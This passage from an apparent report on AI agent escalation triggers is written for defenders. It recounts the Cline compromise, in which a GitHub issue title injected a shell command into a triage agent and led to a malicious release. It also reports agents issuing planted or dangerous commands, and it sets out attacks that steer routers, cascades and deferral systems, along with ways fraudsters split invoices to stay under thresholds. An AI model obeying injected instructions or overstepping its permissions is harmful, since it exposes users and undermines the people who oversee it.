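A similar flaw probably led to a real compromise of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, the issue's title went straight into its prompt, and it could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) reports a test on a copy of the project in which the agent ran the planted command every time. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about a month old.

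Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was its API key for the model provider. But the agent could also write to a cache of reusable files that the project's nightly release job read. That job held credentials for publishing Cline, and they also worked for ordinary releases. An attacker could therefore use an issue title to reach the release system, even though the agent held no publishing credentials.

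The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply despite several attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*, Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data.

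Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got the token. The release job had failed between 31 January and 3 February in ways that suggest someone had tampered with the cache, and the issue agent is the most obvious way the attacker could have gained access. adnanthekhan writes only that the attacker "presumably" exploited this flaw, and the word used in the AI Incident Database is "reportedly".

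### What each defence costs

Isbarov and colleagues compared defences for agents that review proposed code changes. They ran the same nine attacks and five ordinary reviews under each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Leave no GitHub token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Give the agent fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove files that could hold instructions | 3 | 4 |
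| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Don't start the agent for outsiders | 0 | 4 |
| All four of the above | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 9 | 4 |

Not leaving the token on disk has no downside, so every project should do it. With most of the other defences, one ordinary review out of five failed. The counts are small, and the researchers did not adapt their attacks to the defences, so zero successful attacks doesn't mean the agent is safe.

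### Removing the outsider's text

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a filter for agents that read server logs, on the principle that an agent can't follow instructions it never reads.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends the application the same kinds of faulty requests that an attacker would send, but with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. Outsiders can write to any log field where the marker appears. The program then builds a template for each kind of record. When the agent asks for logs, the filter replaces the text in those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original logs.

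None of the attacks succeeded with the filter on. However, the defence found the exposed fields with the same tools that the attack used to reach them, so complete coverage was likely. The filter can miss a field that its setup never tested, such as one on a page that developers add later. Records without a regular structure may also get through, and the filter does not protect against a compromised tool or attacks through other channels.

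The filter seemed to do little harm to the agent's ordinary work. The agent solved 18 of 36 test tasks without it and 17 with it. But all these tasks involved one of two kinds of fault, a wrong network port or an unregistered database user, and an agent can diagnose either without reading what a visitor typed. If a particular input crashes the application, the agent may need to read that input to find the cause.

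The invoice company often needs the outsider's text. A supplier's note that the price includes a fuel surcharge may be the only explanation for a mismatch. The company could have a model without tools read the note and choose from a short list of codes, such as "surcharge claimed" or "delivery split". The agent would see only the code and check the claim against the contract. A dishonest supplier could still get the model to choose the wrong code, but couldn't use the note to give the agent a new instruction.

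### Read-only permissions when the agent starts

A company can limit what the agent can do, on the assumption that some injections will succeed. The agent starts with permission to read and report, and a person or system outside the model must grant any further permission. The systems at Kiro and Azure already work roughly this way.

Telling the agent to behave as if it were read-only also helps, but less reliably than withholding the permission, because the model has to obey. When Shah told the models to report their findings without making repairs, seven of the eight issued the planted command in at most 2% of trials, but Llama 3.3 70B still issued it in 30%.

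Read-only access also prevents harm when nobody is attacking. When Shah let the models make repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command classed as dangerous in 18% of trials on harmless logs. None of the models did so when told only to report.

However, a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it can also publish. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed such a flaw in GitHub's own system for running agents. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) explains that an outsider without credentials could post an issue in an organisation's public project and obtain data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents could read every project in the organisation and post public comments, though Cross found no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the flaw. If an outsider can start an agent, it should be able to read only what that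 outsider may see, or report only to staff.

An agent can often read more than its designers expect. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes login steps that save cloud credentials as ordinary files in the agent's working folder. Models that carefully protected labelled secrets did not always recognise these files as secrets, and Gemini printed one into a log that outsiders could read. The token in Cline's case was restricted too, but Cline's designers had overlooked the cache.

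An agent that only writes reports can also mislead the people who read them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested injections in security logs on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The model's summaries were much easier to corrupt than its classifications or recommended repairs.

### Triggers limited to trusted sources

If outsiders can't start the agent, most of these attacks fail at the first step. By default, the widely used GitHub tools for running Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents start the agent only for accounts that can already change the project. Cline had turned this check off so that the agent would respond to everyone.

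This defence depends on the code correctly identifying who is trusted, and Wiz found that it sometimes didn't. Both tools had an optional setting that let automated accounts start the agent, but they identified such accounts only by name, so an outsider could register one that qualified. An outsider could also get a trusted account, which many projects use for routine software updates, to act on a malicious change, so that the request appeared to come from that account. OpenAI has since tightened its settings, and Anthropic has clarified its documentation.

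Limiting who can trigger an agent also relies on trusted people not passing on outsiders' text. If an employee starts the invoice agent on a supplier's scan, the employee passes the check, but the agent still reads what the supplier wrote.

Some triggers have to respond to outsiders, such as one that starts an agent when a member of the public files a bug report. A website could prevent some attacks by counting errors only from logged-in customers, but then an outage on the login page might never set off the alarm. The owner of such a system would do better to let the public start the agent and restrict the agent's permissions.

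### Human approval

A person can approve a run before the agent starts or approve a change before it takes effect.

Requiring a person to approve each run prevents an attack only if that person rejects the run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the person approves, the agent has the same permissions and reads the same text as before. Approval is also expensive. If clerks had to approve each of the invoice company's 1,094 daily escalations at $12 a case, they would cost about $13,100 a day, while the agent runs would cost $2,188.

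Requiring approval before a change takes less work, because many runs end without one. However, it depends on the reviewer recognising a bad recommendation, which this kind of attack makes difficult. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often supported the attacker's explanation with true details the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details made the false diagnosis more convincing. The researchers didn't test whether engineers would approve such repairs, but the security analysts in the earlier study usually failed to name an alarm's actual cause, so relying on reviewers to notice a false one would be unwise.

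In the last row of the table above, the agent could advise but not merge, so it could no longer approve a malicious change by itself. But it still overlooked the flaw in its reviews, and a busy maintainer might merge the change because of them.

A reviewer needs evidence the outsider couldn't have written. The code can help by marking which parts of a recommendation came from fields outsiders can write to, using the same list of fields that AIOpsShield builds. If the invoice agent recommends new bank details, the clerk should phone the supplier on the number already on file, not one printed on the invoice.

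## Inputs shaped to stay below the trigger

A *suppressed escalation* is a missed escalation that someone causes on purpose. A supplier who bills for goods it never delivered wants the code to handle the invoice, because the agent might ask the warehouse what arrived, so the supplier shapes the invoice to avoid setting off the trigger. An employee who steers orders to a relative's firm has the same interest in avoiding escalation, as does an intruder who doesn't want to set off an alarm.

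Suppressing escalations leaves much less evidence than forcing them. If a supplier forces 1,000 escalations, the log and the bill both show 1,000 extra runs. Suppressing ten leaves only ten ordinary paid invoices and lowers the agent bill by $20. The daily count of escalations drops from 1,094 to 1,084, which nobody would notice because chance alone typically moves it by about 33 in either direction.

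### Splitting amounts to stay under a known threshold

The easiest thresholds to avoid are fixed ones that outsiders know. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Someone with $48,000 in cash can avoid the report by depositing $9,600 on each of five days. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was legally obtained.

Splitting transactions takes more work when the threshold is lower. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico to also report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 until March 2027. Staying under $1,000 would take at least 49 transactions instead of five. But the order also produces reports on many people with nothing to hide, and it applies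 only in certain ZIP codes, so customers who want to avoid a report can go elsewhere.

A supplier can also stay under a threshold without splitting anything. Overcharging by 1.9%, just inside the 2% price tolerance, gains $95 on every $5,000 order.

Many governments require open competition for contracts above a certain value, so an official who wants to choose the winner has a reason to keep a contract just below that value. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold found that Czech contracts bunched just below such limits after a reform let officials choose who could bid on smaller contracts.

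### How bunching reveals manipulation

Examining many invoices together can show whether suppliers chose amounts to avoid a threshold, even though nobody can tell from a single invoice for $9,800. The distribution of honest amounts should not change abruptly at a limit that has nothing to do with the goods.

Suppose the invoice company sends every invoice of $10,000 or more to the agent. It counts a quarter's invoices by amount and fits a smooth trend to the bands well away from $10,000:

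| Amount | Expected from the trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| $8,500–$8,999 | 204 | 207 |
| $9,000–$9,499 | 196 | 193 |
| $9,500–$9,999 | 188 | 268 |
| $10,000–$10,499 | 180 | 130 |
| $10,500–$10,999 | 172 | 170 |

The band just below the threshold has 80 more invoices than expected. Chance would usually account for about 14, so the excess is almost certainly real. The band just above has 50 fewer than expected, which suggests suppliers trimmed about 50 invoices to get under the limit. The other 30 may come from larger bills that suppliers split.

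About 30% of the 268 invoices are therefore suspect, though the count doesn't show which ones. The company could send all 268 to the agent for $536, or start with suppliers who have several invoices in the band.

Some bunching just below the threshold is innocent. A supplier might price a job at $9,999 because it looks cheaper, or offer a discount to spare the customer some paperwork. If the company introduced the threshold recently, it can compare how many prices fell in that range before and after, since ordinary pricing habits would appear in both periods.

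A careful fraudster can also avoid the band. Seven invoices of about $6,900 add up to the same $48,000 and barely change the count in any one band. The test works best against people who stay as close to the limit as they can.

### Pushing hard requests to the cheaper model

With a learned trigger, a sender can lower the score without changing the amount or anything else of substance. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the same four routers that they had attacked in the other direction. They added prefixes to requests bound for the expensive model and counted how many went to the cheap one instead. The table compares the two directions on school maths questions, for attackers who could read the router's scores and attackers who couldn't:

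| How the router scores a request | To expensive model, scores visible | To cheap model, scores visible | To expensive model, scores hidden | To cheap model, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past requests | 90% | 71% | 79% | 18% |
| Learned match between requests and models | 99% | 95% | 63% | 77% |
| Small text classifier | 99% | 74% | 90% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 86% | 10% | 41% | 30% |

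Suppressing escalation was harder in seven of the eight comparisons. It sometimes backfired on the fine-tuned language model. With multiple-choice questions, the share of requests going to the cheap model fell from 50% to 32.5%, probably because the added gibberish made the questions look more complex.

The exception is the router that learns to match requests to models. It resisted forced escalation relatively well on multiple-choice questions, but it was the easiest to push towards the cheap model, and those attacks succeeded more than 54% of the time in every test. A company that tested routers only against forced escalation might choose the one most vulnerable to suppression.

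On that router, successful attacks cut the share of correct maths answers from 38% to 15%, about what the cheap model achieves alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that difficult requests are easier to push below the trigger, because the maths questions had the highest difficulty scores and were affected most. If so, the requests that need escalation would be the easiest to stop from getting it, but three sets of questions are too few to confirm this.

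In this part of the study, the attacker intercepts other people's requests, which requires some access. A dishonest supplier doesn't need this access because it writes the invoice. Attackers can also reroute harmful requests to a less guarded model, so every model behind a router needs adequate safeguards.

The detector that Zhang and colleagues built may not catch inputs shaped to stay below the trigger, because they trained it on easy requests with prefixes meant to force escalation and measured how well it blocked those attacks. Screening only the invoices that the trigger selects saves money when defending against forced escalation, but it would miss every invoice altered to avoid escalation.

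### Making a cascade accept a wrong answer

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades in which a small language model answers first and a second small model judges the answer. If the judge rejects it, a large model takes over. The researchers added text to the end of each request, part of it to make the first model answer wrongly and part to influence the judge. In one version of the attack, they tried to make the judge accept every wrong answer:

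| Task | Correct before the attack | Correct after | Change in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying headlines | 78% | 23% | −46% |
| Classifying legal sentences | 71% | 21% | −66% |
| Classifying news articles | 78% | 19.5% | −67% |

A manager who watched only the bill would think the cascade had improved.

Sun and colleagues also derive how much accuracy a cascade loses compared with using the large model for everything. With two models, the difference in error rate is

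(share of cases kept) × (small model's error rate on those cases − large model's error rate on the same cases)

An attacker can increase the first factor by getting the judge to keep more cases, or the second by getting it to keep the cases where the small model does worst. Without an attack, a cascade can be more accurate than its large model. In one of the paper's tests, the cascade was right 78% of the time and the large model alone 76%, although the paper argues that a cascade is normally less accurate because the large model should do at least as well on the cases the small one keeps. After the attack, the cascade was right 21% of the time, while the large model, given the same altered text, was right 63% of the time. Most of the damage came from wrong answers that never reached the large model. The judge's decisions were right 86.5% of the time before the attack and 18% after it.

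The added text also worked on cascades with different models, though less well. Across eight pairings of an added text with a cascade of open models, accuracy fell from 82–86% to 37–53%, and costs fell by 14–57%. On cascades of commercial models, accuracy fell from 91–94% to 74–76%.

Standard defences recovered only part of the loss. On the headlines, random noise raised accuracy under attack from 23% to 29%, and three filters for odd-looking text raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 46% of ordinary headlines.

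Sun and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal escalation patterns. This would expose an attack on a large share of traffic, because the cascade would suddenly call its large model much less often. It wouldn't expose a supplier who suppresses ten escalations out of 1,094.

### Attacks on learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a trigger to estimate which decision-maker will do best on each case, and an attacker can mislead that estimate too. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a separate allocator is trained to choose among a main model and several experts that have already been trained. The attacker makes small changes to the input, such as shifting each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The paper assumes that these changes affect only the allocator, so the main model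 and experts answer as they would have answered the original input.

In one attack, the attacker chooses which decision-maker gets the case. Choosing the main model suppresses escalation. In another, the attacker only tries to make the allocator choose badly.

Montreuil and colleagues also propose a defence called SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral). It trains the allocator to choose well and to keep its scores steady when the input changes slightly. For an input x and a decision-maker j, the training loss is

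Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν × max ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖

Φ is the ordinary loss for choosing j, r contains the allocator's scores, and Δ lists how far j's score is above each of the others. The maximum covers every altered input x′ the attacker is allowed to make. ρ scales the scores, and ν controls how much steadiness counts. During training, the system weights the loss for each j by the cost of the alternatives.

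Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the whole system's worst-case loss is within ε₀ + 0.69ε₁ of the best achievable if the main model's loss is within ε₀ of the best possible and the allocator's training loss is within ε₁ of its minimum. Their proof is for a loss that is harder to minimise than SARD's, and they extend a similar bound to SARD. The bound doesn't ensure that the best achievable loss is low or that any particular case will reach the right decision-maker, and it covers only changes within the chosen size.

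They tested SARD on photographs in 100 categories, with three simulated experts. The main model alone was right 61.0% of the time, and the weakest expert 5.8%:

| Condition | Standard allocator | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack keeps cases with the main model | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Attack sends cases to the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |
| Attack causes any bad choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |

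Suppression removed nearly all the benefit of the experts, since the main model achieves 61.1% without them. It did much less damage than the other attacks because the main model was reasonably good on its own.

SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 points on unaltered photographs and raises it by 3.7 points on photographs where an attacker suppresses escalation. If every error costs the same, SARD is worth using against suppression only when attackers alter more than 61% of the photographs. Against attacks that send cases to the weakest expert, the threshold is about 10%. But a fraudster picks expensive cases. If errors on attacked cases cost 100 times as much as other errors, SARD would be worth using against suppression when only 1.5% of cases are attacks.

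In the other two tests, SARD reduced performance on clean data less, but there was little to gain against suppression. For predicting house prices, SARD did not worsen predictions on clean data, and suppression raised the standard allocator's error only from 0.17 to 0.19. For finding objects in photographs, SARD lowered the score on clean data from 44.4 to 43.9. Under suppression, both allocators scored 39.5, the same as the main model alone, so SARD gave no protection. A company that fears suppression should look at that result separately, because SARD's strong figures against other attacks can obscure it.

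### Secret and random thresholds

If suppliers know the $10,000 threshold, the company could replace it with a secret one, but a supplier who can tell which invoices the agent read could still estimate the new threshold. Suppose the supplier knows only that it lies between $5,000 and $15,000. The supplier can send an invoice for $10,000, then one for $7,500 if the agent read the first or $12,500 if it didn't, and keep halving the range this way. Seven invoices narrow it to less than $80.

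To keep the threshold secret, the company also has to hide which invoices the agent read. It could pay every approved invoice on its due date, whether or not the agent read it, and avoid asking suppliers questions that only the agent would ask. It can't hide the threshold from employees who run the system, and hiding it doesn't stop a supplier who sends very small invoices.

Secrecy protects learned triggers even less. The prefixes of Shafran and colleagues and the image border of Liu and colleagues both force escalation, and neither attack depended on knowing the threshold. Attacks that suppress escalation can transfer too, as Sun and colleagues showed by moving text between cascades.

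A random threshold is harder to learn than a fixed one. Suppose the company draws a new threshold for each invoice, anywhere between $5,000 and $15,000 with equal probability. An invoice for $9,600 then has a 46% chance of going to the agent, and the chance that at least one of five such invoices goes is 1 − 0.54^5, or 95%. Someone who probes the system can learn these odds but can't predict the next threshold. The drawback is that the agent reads some invoices below $10,000 that it would have skipped under a fixed $10,000 threshold, and skips some above $10,000 that it would have read.

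Random thresholds fail if a supplier can resubmit an invoice. A supplier who withdraws and resubmits a $9,600 invoice whenever the agent questions it has a 90% chance of getting it through within three attempts. The company can prevent this by drawing one threshold per purchase order and keeping it for every resubmission. But five invoices split from the same order would then share a threshold and have a 54% chance of all getting through, so the company also needs to add them together.

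### Totals and random audits

A running total defeats simple splitting. US banks must add up a customer's cash transactions within a day, and the invoice company could add up each supplier's invoices over 30 days. The table shows the chance that someone examines at least one invoice from a $48,000 fraud, with each rule used alone. The audit rows assume 300 checks a day and an average invoice of $500:

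| Rule | One invoice of $48,000 | Five of $9,600 | Ten of $4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of $10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random threshold, $5,000–$15,000 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 30-day total of $10,000 per supplier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random audit, equal chance per invoice | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Random audit, equal chance per dollar | 29% | 26% | 25% |

The 30-day total looks best here, but a fraudster can get around it by waiting out the 30 days or billing through several companies. It also flags every honest supplier who regularly bills more than $10,000 a month. Comparing the total with the supplier's orders and usual volume would reduce those needless escalations.

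Totals also expose small overcharges. Honest price differences often go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are spread evenly between −2% and +2%, their average over 40 invoices will usually be within about 0.4% of zero. A supplier who always charges 1.9% too much therefore stands out, even though no single invoice exceeds the tolerance. Permitted surcharges also raise the average, so the company should remove them before calculating it.

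Random audits work even against attacks nobody has thought of, because nothing in an invoice can change whether it is selected. But they are unlikely to catch any one fraudulent invoice. Auditors can improve the odds with monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. With the same 300 checks, the chance of examining part of the $48,000 fraud rises to at least 25%, however the supplier divides it. This method provides less evidence about small invoices, though. A check also prevents a loss only if a clerk finishes it before the company pays.

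### When defences against the two attacks conflict

Requiring two signals to start the agent protects against forced escalation but makes suppression easier. If the agent starts only when a learned score and a structured field both look unusual, a supplier can avoid it by making either one look normal. If one unusual signal is enough, the supplier has to make both look normal. Suppose the supplier can do this for each signal 70% of the time, independently. It then avoids the agent 91% of the time when both signals are required and 49% of the time when either is enough. The company could require both signals for small invoices, where a missed error costs little, and accept either for large ones.

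A detector for forced escalation creates a similar opening if the company lets the code pay any invoice that the detector flags. A fraudster could add a suspicious prefix so that the agent never reads the invoice. The company should hold flagged invoices for a clerk instead.

Basing the trigger on fields that the sender can't write to helps prevent both attacks. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that users may look for requests whose difficulty a router underestimates, or instruct it to treat a request as easy. They recommend routing on validated information, such as the task type that the calling program declares, and on a fixed list of safety overrides. For an invoice, the company's own order and delivery records provide validated information.

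A sender's history is a weaker safeguard, because a patient fraudster can build one. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds that account for how long a bank has known a customer. This would spare many honest customers but also make an old account more valuable to a criminal.

A patient attacker can also corrupt a learned trigger. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a router's past decisions can become its training data, so an attacker who submits many requests may influence later versions. If the invoice company counts every undisputed payment as correct, each suppressed escalation makes the next version of the trigger less likely to escalate similar invoices. The company should train the trigger on invoices that a clerk has checked, including a random sample of the ones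 the code paid.

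## Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold that is right when a team sets it can be wrong a year later, even if nobody attacks the system, because the cases, the code, the agent or the costs have changed. Such change is called *drift*.

### Five things that can change

The invoice company escalates a $50 invoice when p, the chance that the code is right, is below q − c/L = 0.95 − 2/50 = 0.91. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the trigger as it was:

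| What changes | Example | Effect on the rule | Right threshold | Result of the old setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | More foreign-currency invoices arrive, with the same scores as domestic ones | p falls at a given score | 0.91 | Missed escalations |
| Right answers | A contract stops allowing a fuel surcharge | p falls at a given score | 0.91 | Missed escalations |
| Code | An engineer fixes the function that reads one supplier's invoices | p rises at a given score | 0.91 | Needless escalations |
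| Agent's model | A new version is right 98% of the time | q rises | 0.94 | Missed escalations |
| Costs | The price of a run falls from $2 to 50 cents | c falls | 0.94 | Missed escalations |

The first three changes make the scores wrong, and the last two make the threshold wrong. All five can also happen in the opposite direction. If a new model version is right only 90% of the time, the threshold should fall to 0.86. Under the old threshold, the agent gets invoices that the code would handle at lower cost.

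A change in the mix of invoices does harm when easy and hard cases get the same score. That is how the earlier group of domestic and foreign-currency invoices went over its error limit without any change in the code. If the score separates the kinds of invoice, a change in the mix does no harm, because each invoice keeps the same p and only the number of escalations changes.

When an agent improves, it should get more work, but this is easy to overlook because nothing appears broken. Suppose 500 invoices a day fall in each percentage point of p near the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.91 to 0.94 adds 1,500 runs a day and saves an average of 75 cents on each, so leaving it at 0.91 wastes $1,125 a day. The company can save this money only if the agent has capacity for the extra runs.

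### A router threshold set on the wrong questions

The clearest example of a threshold failing on new cases comes from Shafran and colleagues' preparation for an attack. They wanted each of their four routers to send half of all requests to the expensive model, so they set the thresholds for chat using 55,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. With those thresholds, the routers sent about 98% of multiple-choice exam questions and school maths problems to the expensive model.

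At the illustrative prices used earlier, going from 50% to 98% almost doubles the average cost of a request, from $0.0078 to $0.0147. The increase happens because users ask a different kind of question.

Whether the extra calls are worth the money depends on how much more accurate the expensive model is. In the main pair that Shafran and colleagues tested, the expensive model got 57% of the maths problems right and the cheap one 33%, but on the exam questions they scored 66% and 64%. If an error costs 25 times as much as a call, escalation is worthwhile for the average maths problem but not for the average exam question. The routers escalated nearly all of both. A threshold set to escalate a fixed share of requests can't respond to this difference, because the people setting it don't take the models' accuracy into account.

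A smaller change in the questions also mattered. On 72 open-ended test questions, the thresholds from Chatbot Arena sent between 57% and 81% to the expensive model, depending on the router. Chance would typically move the share by about six points from 50%, so it doesn't explain the 81%. When the researchers set new thresholds using 1,000 questions of the same kind as the test questions, between 43% and 56% of exam and maths questions went to the expensive model, about what chance would produce in test samples of 100.

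### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

Priye and colleagues compared two kinds of drift in a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent. The classifier answers only when its score passes a threshold, which they had certified to keep at least 90% of its answers correct. In some tests, they raised the share of requests that fit none of the categories. In others, they didn't change the requests but turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors.

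| Change and response | Correct among answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category, old threshold | 75.3% | not reported |
| Same change, reweighting with the exact new mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Same change, reweighting with an estimated mix | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Changed right answers at 5% severity, new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Changed right answers at 10% severity, new labels | no threshold certified | 0% |

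*Reweighting* makes old labelled cases resemble the new mix of requests. The exact version did this by discarding cases. For example, raising the share of requests that fit no category from 6.25% to 30% would require discarding about five sixths of the other requests, leaving about a fifth of the sample. The smaller sample probably explains part of the loss in coverage, since a threshold is harder to certify with fewer cases. The estimated version answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

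Reweighting can't repair a change in the right answers. It multiplies the importance of each old case x by

w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was before)

If the inputs are as common as before, every weight is 1 and nothing changes.

For example, suppose a supplier's contract allows a $40 fuel surcharge on each invoice until the end of June, and the code has a rule that accepts it. In July the supplier keeps adding the surcharge, and the code accepts the invoices with the same scores. The amounts, wording and number of invoices haven't changed, so a program that compares July's invoices with June's finds no difference. The company discovers the mistake only when someone checks an invoice against the new contract terms.

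A small change takes a long time to notice, even with some checking. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that obtained the right answer for 5% of traffic. When the change had a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If the invoice company checks 5% of 2,000 invoices, a 2.5-point rise in the error rate adds two or three errors to the 100 it checks, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. The company keeps paying wrong invoices while it waits for more evidence.

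### When high confidence stops marking easy cases

A stricter threshold may not protect a team from drift, because the most confident cases may not remain the safest. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with artificial data and with a cancer-detection task in which the test images came from a different hospital. As the data changed more, their classifiers' accuracy on the cases they kept fell further below what a perfect ranking would give, because abstaining no longer left mainly easy cases.

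*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme case in small open models that work like Jev, choosing from a list of options and giving each a probability. Qwen3-0.6B was right 73% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 18% of the time when sorting banking requests into 77 types. Even after fine-tuning on other tasks, it was wrong on 30% to 60% of the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, both for banking requests and for financial news. No threshold could have let the model handle many of these cases itself at an acceptable error rate.

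### Which rules kept errors within the limit

Saeed and colleagues compared ways of deciding when such a model should answer, with a limit of 10% errors among its answers. They tested each rule in nine changed conditions, such as a new subject, a different share of each answer or reworded options. With three training runs per condition, each rule had 27 tests:

| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over the limit | Cases answered | Qwen3-4B: tests over the limit | Cases answered |
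|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Answer only if a list of plausible options has one entry | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Certified threshold on a learned risk score | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
| Stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

The learned risk score is a small predictor of errors, trained on signals such as the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. With the smaller model, its threshold broke the limit a third as often as a threshold on the highest probability, although both passed the same statistical test. A plausible reason, according to Saeed and colleagues, is that a given probability means something different with four options than with 77.

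The full method also estimates which known kind of data an input resembles and picks a threshold to match, but this barely changed the results. Using the stricter of two thresholds for every input had a larger effect. One threshold came from familiar data, and the other from two extra datasets chosen to stand in for unknown changes. Using the stricter threshold reduced coverage by 7.4 percentage points with the larger model. The researchers noticed this rule only after looking at the results, so it needs a new test.

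These rules are guaranteed to stay within the limit with 90% confidence if nothing changes, which would allow about three failures in 27. The best rules therefore did about as well under drift as the guarantee requires without drift. However, they did so partly by declining almost every case in some conditions, and a rule that never answers can't exceed the limit. The learned score with a certified threshold answered almost nothing on the banking requests and financial news. With a limit of 5%, the full method answered 0% of the changed cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

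*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee that a rule will hold under arbitrary change requires either assumptions about the change or a system that can decline to act.

A strict escalation threshold sends more cases to the agent, so it is cautious only while the agent is reliable. If the invoice company adopts 0.94 as a permanent safety margin, it is protected when the code gets worse. But if a new agent version is right only 90% of the time, the margin sends more invoices to an unreliable agent. A company that worries about both problems should set the margin for the code and test the agent separately.

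### Alarms for drift

Most changes do affect the inputs or the answers, and simple monitors can detect many of them. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 from a changed condition. The table shows how often two of their monitors raised an alarm, with the range covering both models:

| Monitor | New subject | Cases that may fit no option | Different share of each answer | Changed options |
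|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of inputs from familiar ones | 97–98% | 98% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Count of each answer the model gives | 94–97% | 94–98% | 95–99% | 64–70% |

The distance monitor misses a change in how often each answer occurs, because each input still resembles earlier ones. Counting the answers reveals the change after about 36 cases. The count also takes little compute in an ordinary program. An invoice company could track the daily share of invoices that pass each check or need a currency conversion. Neither monitor would detect the expired fuel surcharge, since the inputs and the code's answers both stay the same.

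The researchers set each monitor to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of quiet streams, but the count raised one in 6% of them with one model and 10% with the other.

An alarm helps only if the response to it works. When Saeed and colleagues switched to the stricter threshold after an alarm, the share of streams over the error limit on general-knowledge questions fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. In one condition, the switch made the results worse because it reduced the number of answers without making the remaining ones safer.

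### Recalibrating, with and without labels

The most direct repair is to label new cases and reset the threshold. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) measured how much the labels help. They used *conformal prediction*, in which a model lists plausible answers and a threshold determines how many are included. They aimed for the list to contain the right answer 80% of the time. A system using this method could answer when the list has one entry and escalate otherwise.

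They set the threshold on clean photographs in ten categories, then altered the photographs and added more and more noise:

| How they set the threshold | Mild change | Medium change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clean photographs | 76% | 52% | 30% |
| New photographs, with the model's own answers as labels | 70% | 49% | 29% |
| New photographs, some uncertain ones given random labels | 90% | 91% | 78% |
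| New photographs with correct labels | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Treating the model's own answers as correct was slightly worse than leaving the threshold alone. On handwritten digits it helped somewhat but still fell short of the target. An invoice company does the same thing if it recalibrates on undisputed payments, because it counts the code's results as correct. Random labels for uncertain cases kept the lists near or above the target, but made them longer than necessary under mild and medium change.

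Correct labels restored the 80% every time, but the average list grew from one option to five. Recalibration can correct the threshold but can't restore the model's usefulness. For the invoice company, this would mean an accurate threshold that sends far more invoices to the agent.

A team also has to decide how far back its labels should go. Suppose the invoice company checks 300 unescalated invoices a day and uses the last 30 days of labels. If the error rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%, the 30-day average is only 0.4% after ten days, because two thirds of the labels are from before the change. A five-day window contains only new labels by the sixth day, but it has just 1,500 of them. At the normal rate, those would include one or two errors, too few to measure the rate well. The team can use the long window normally and discard the old labels when it knows of a change, such as a new contract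 or a software release.

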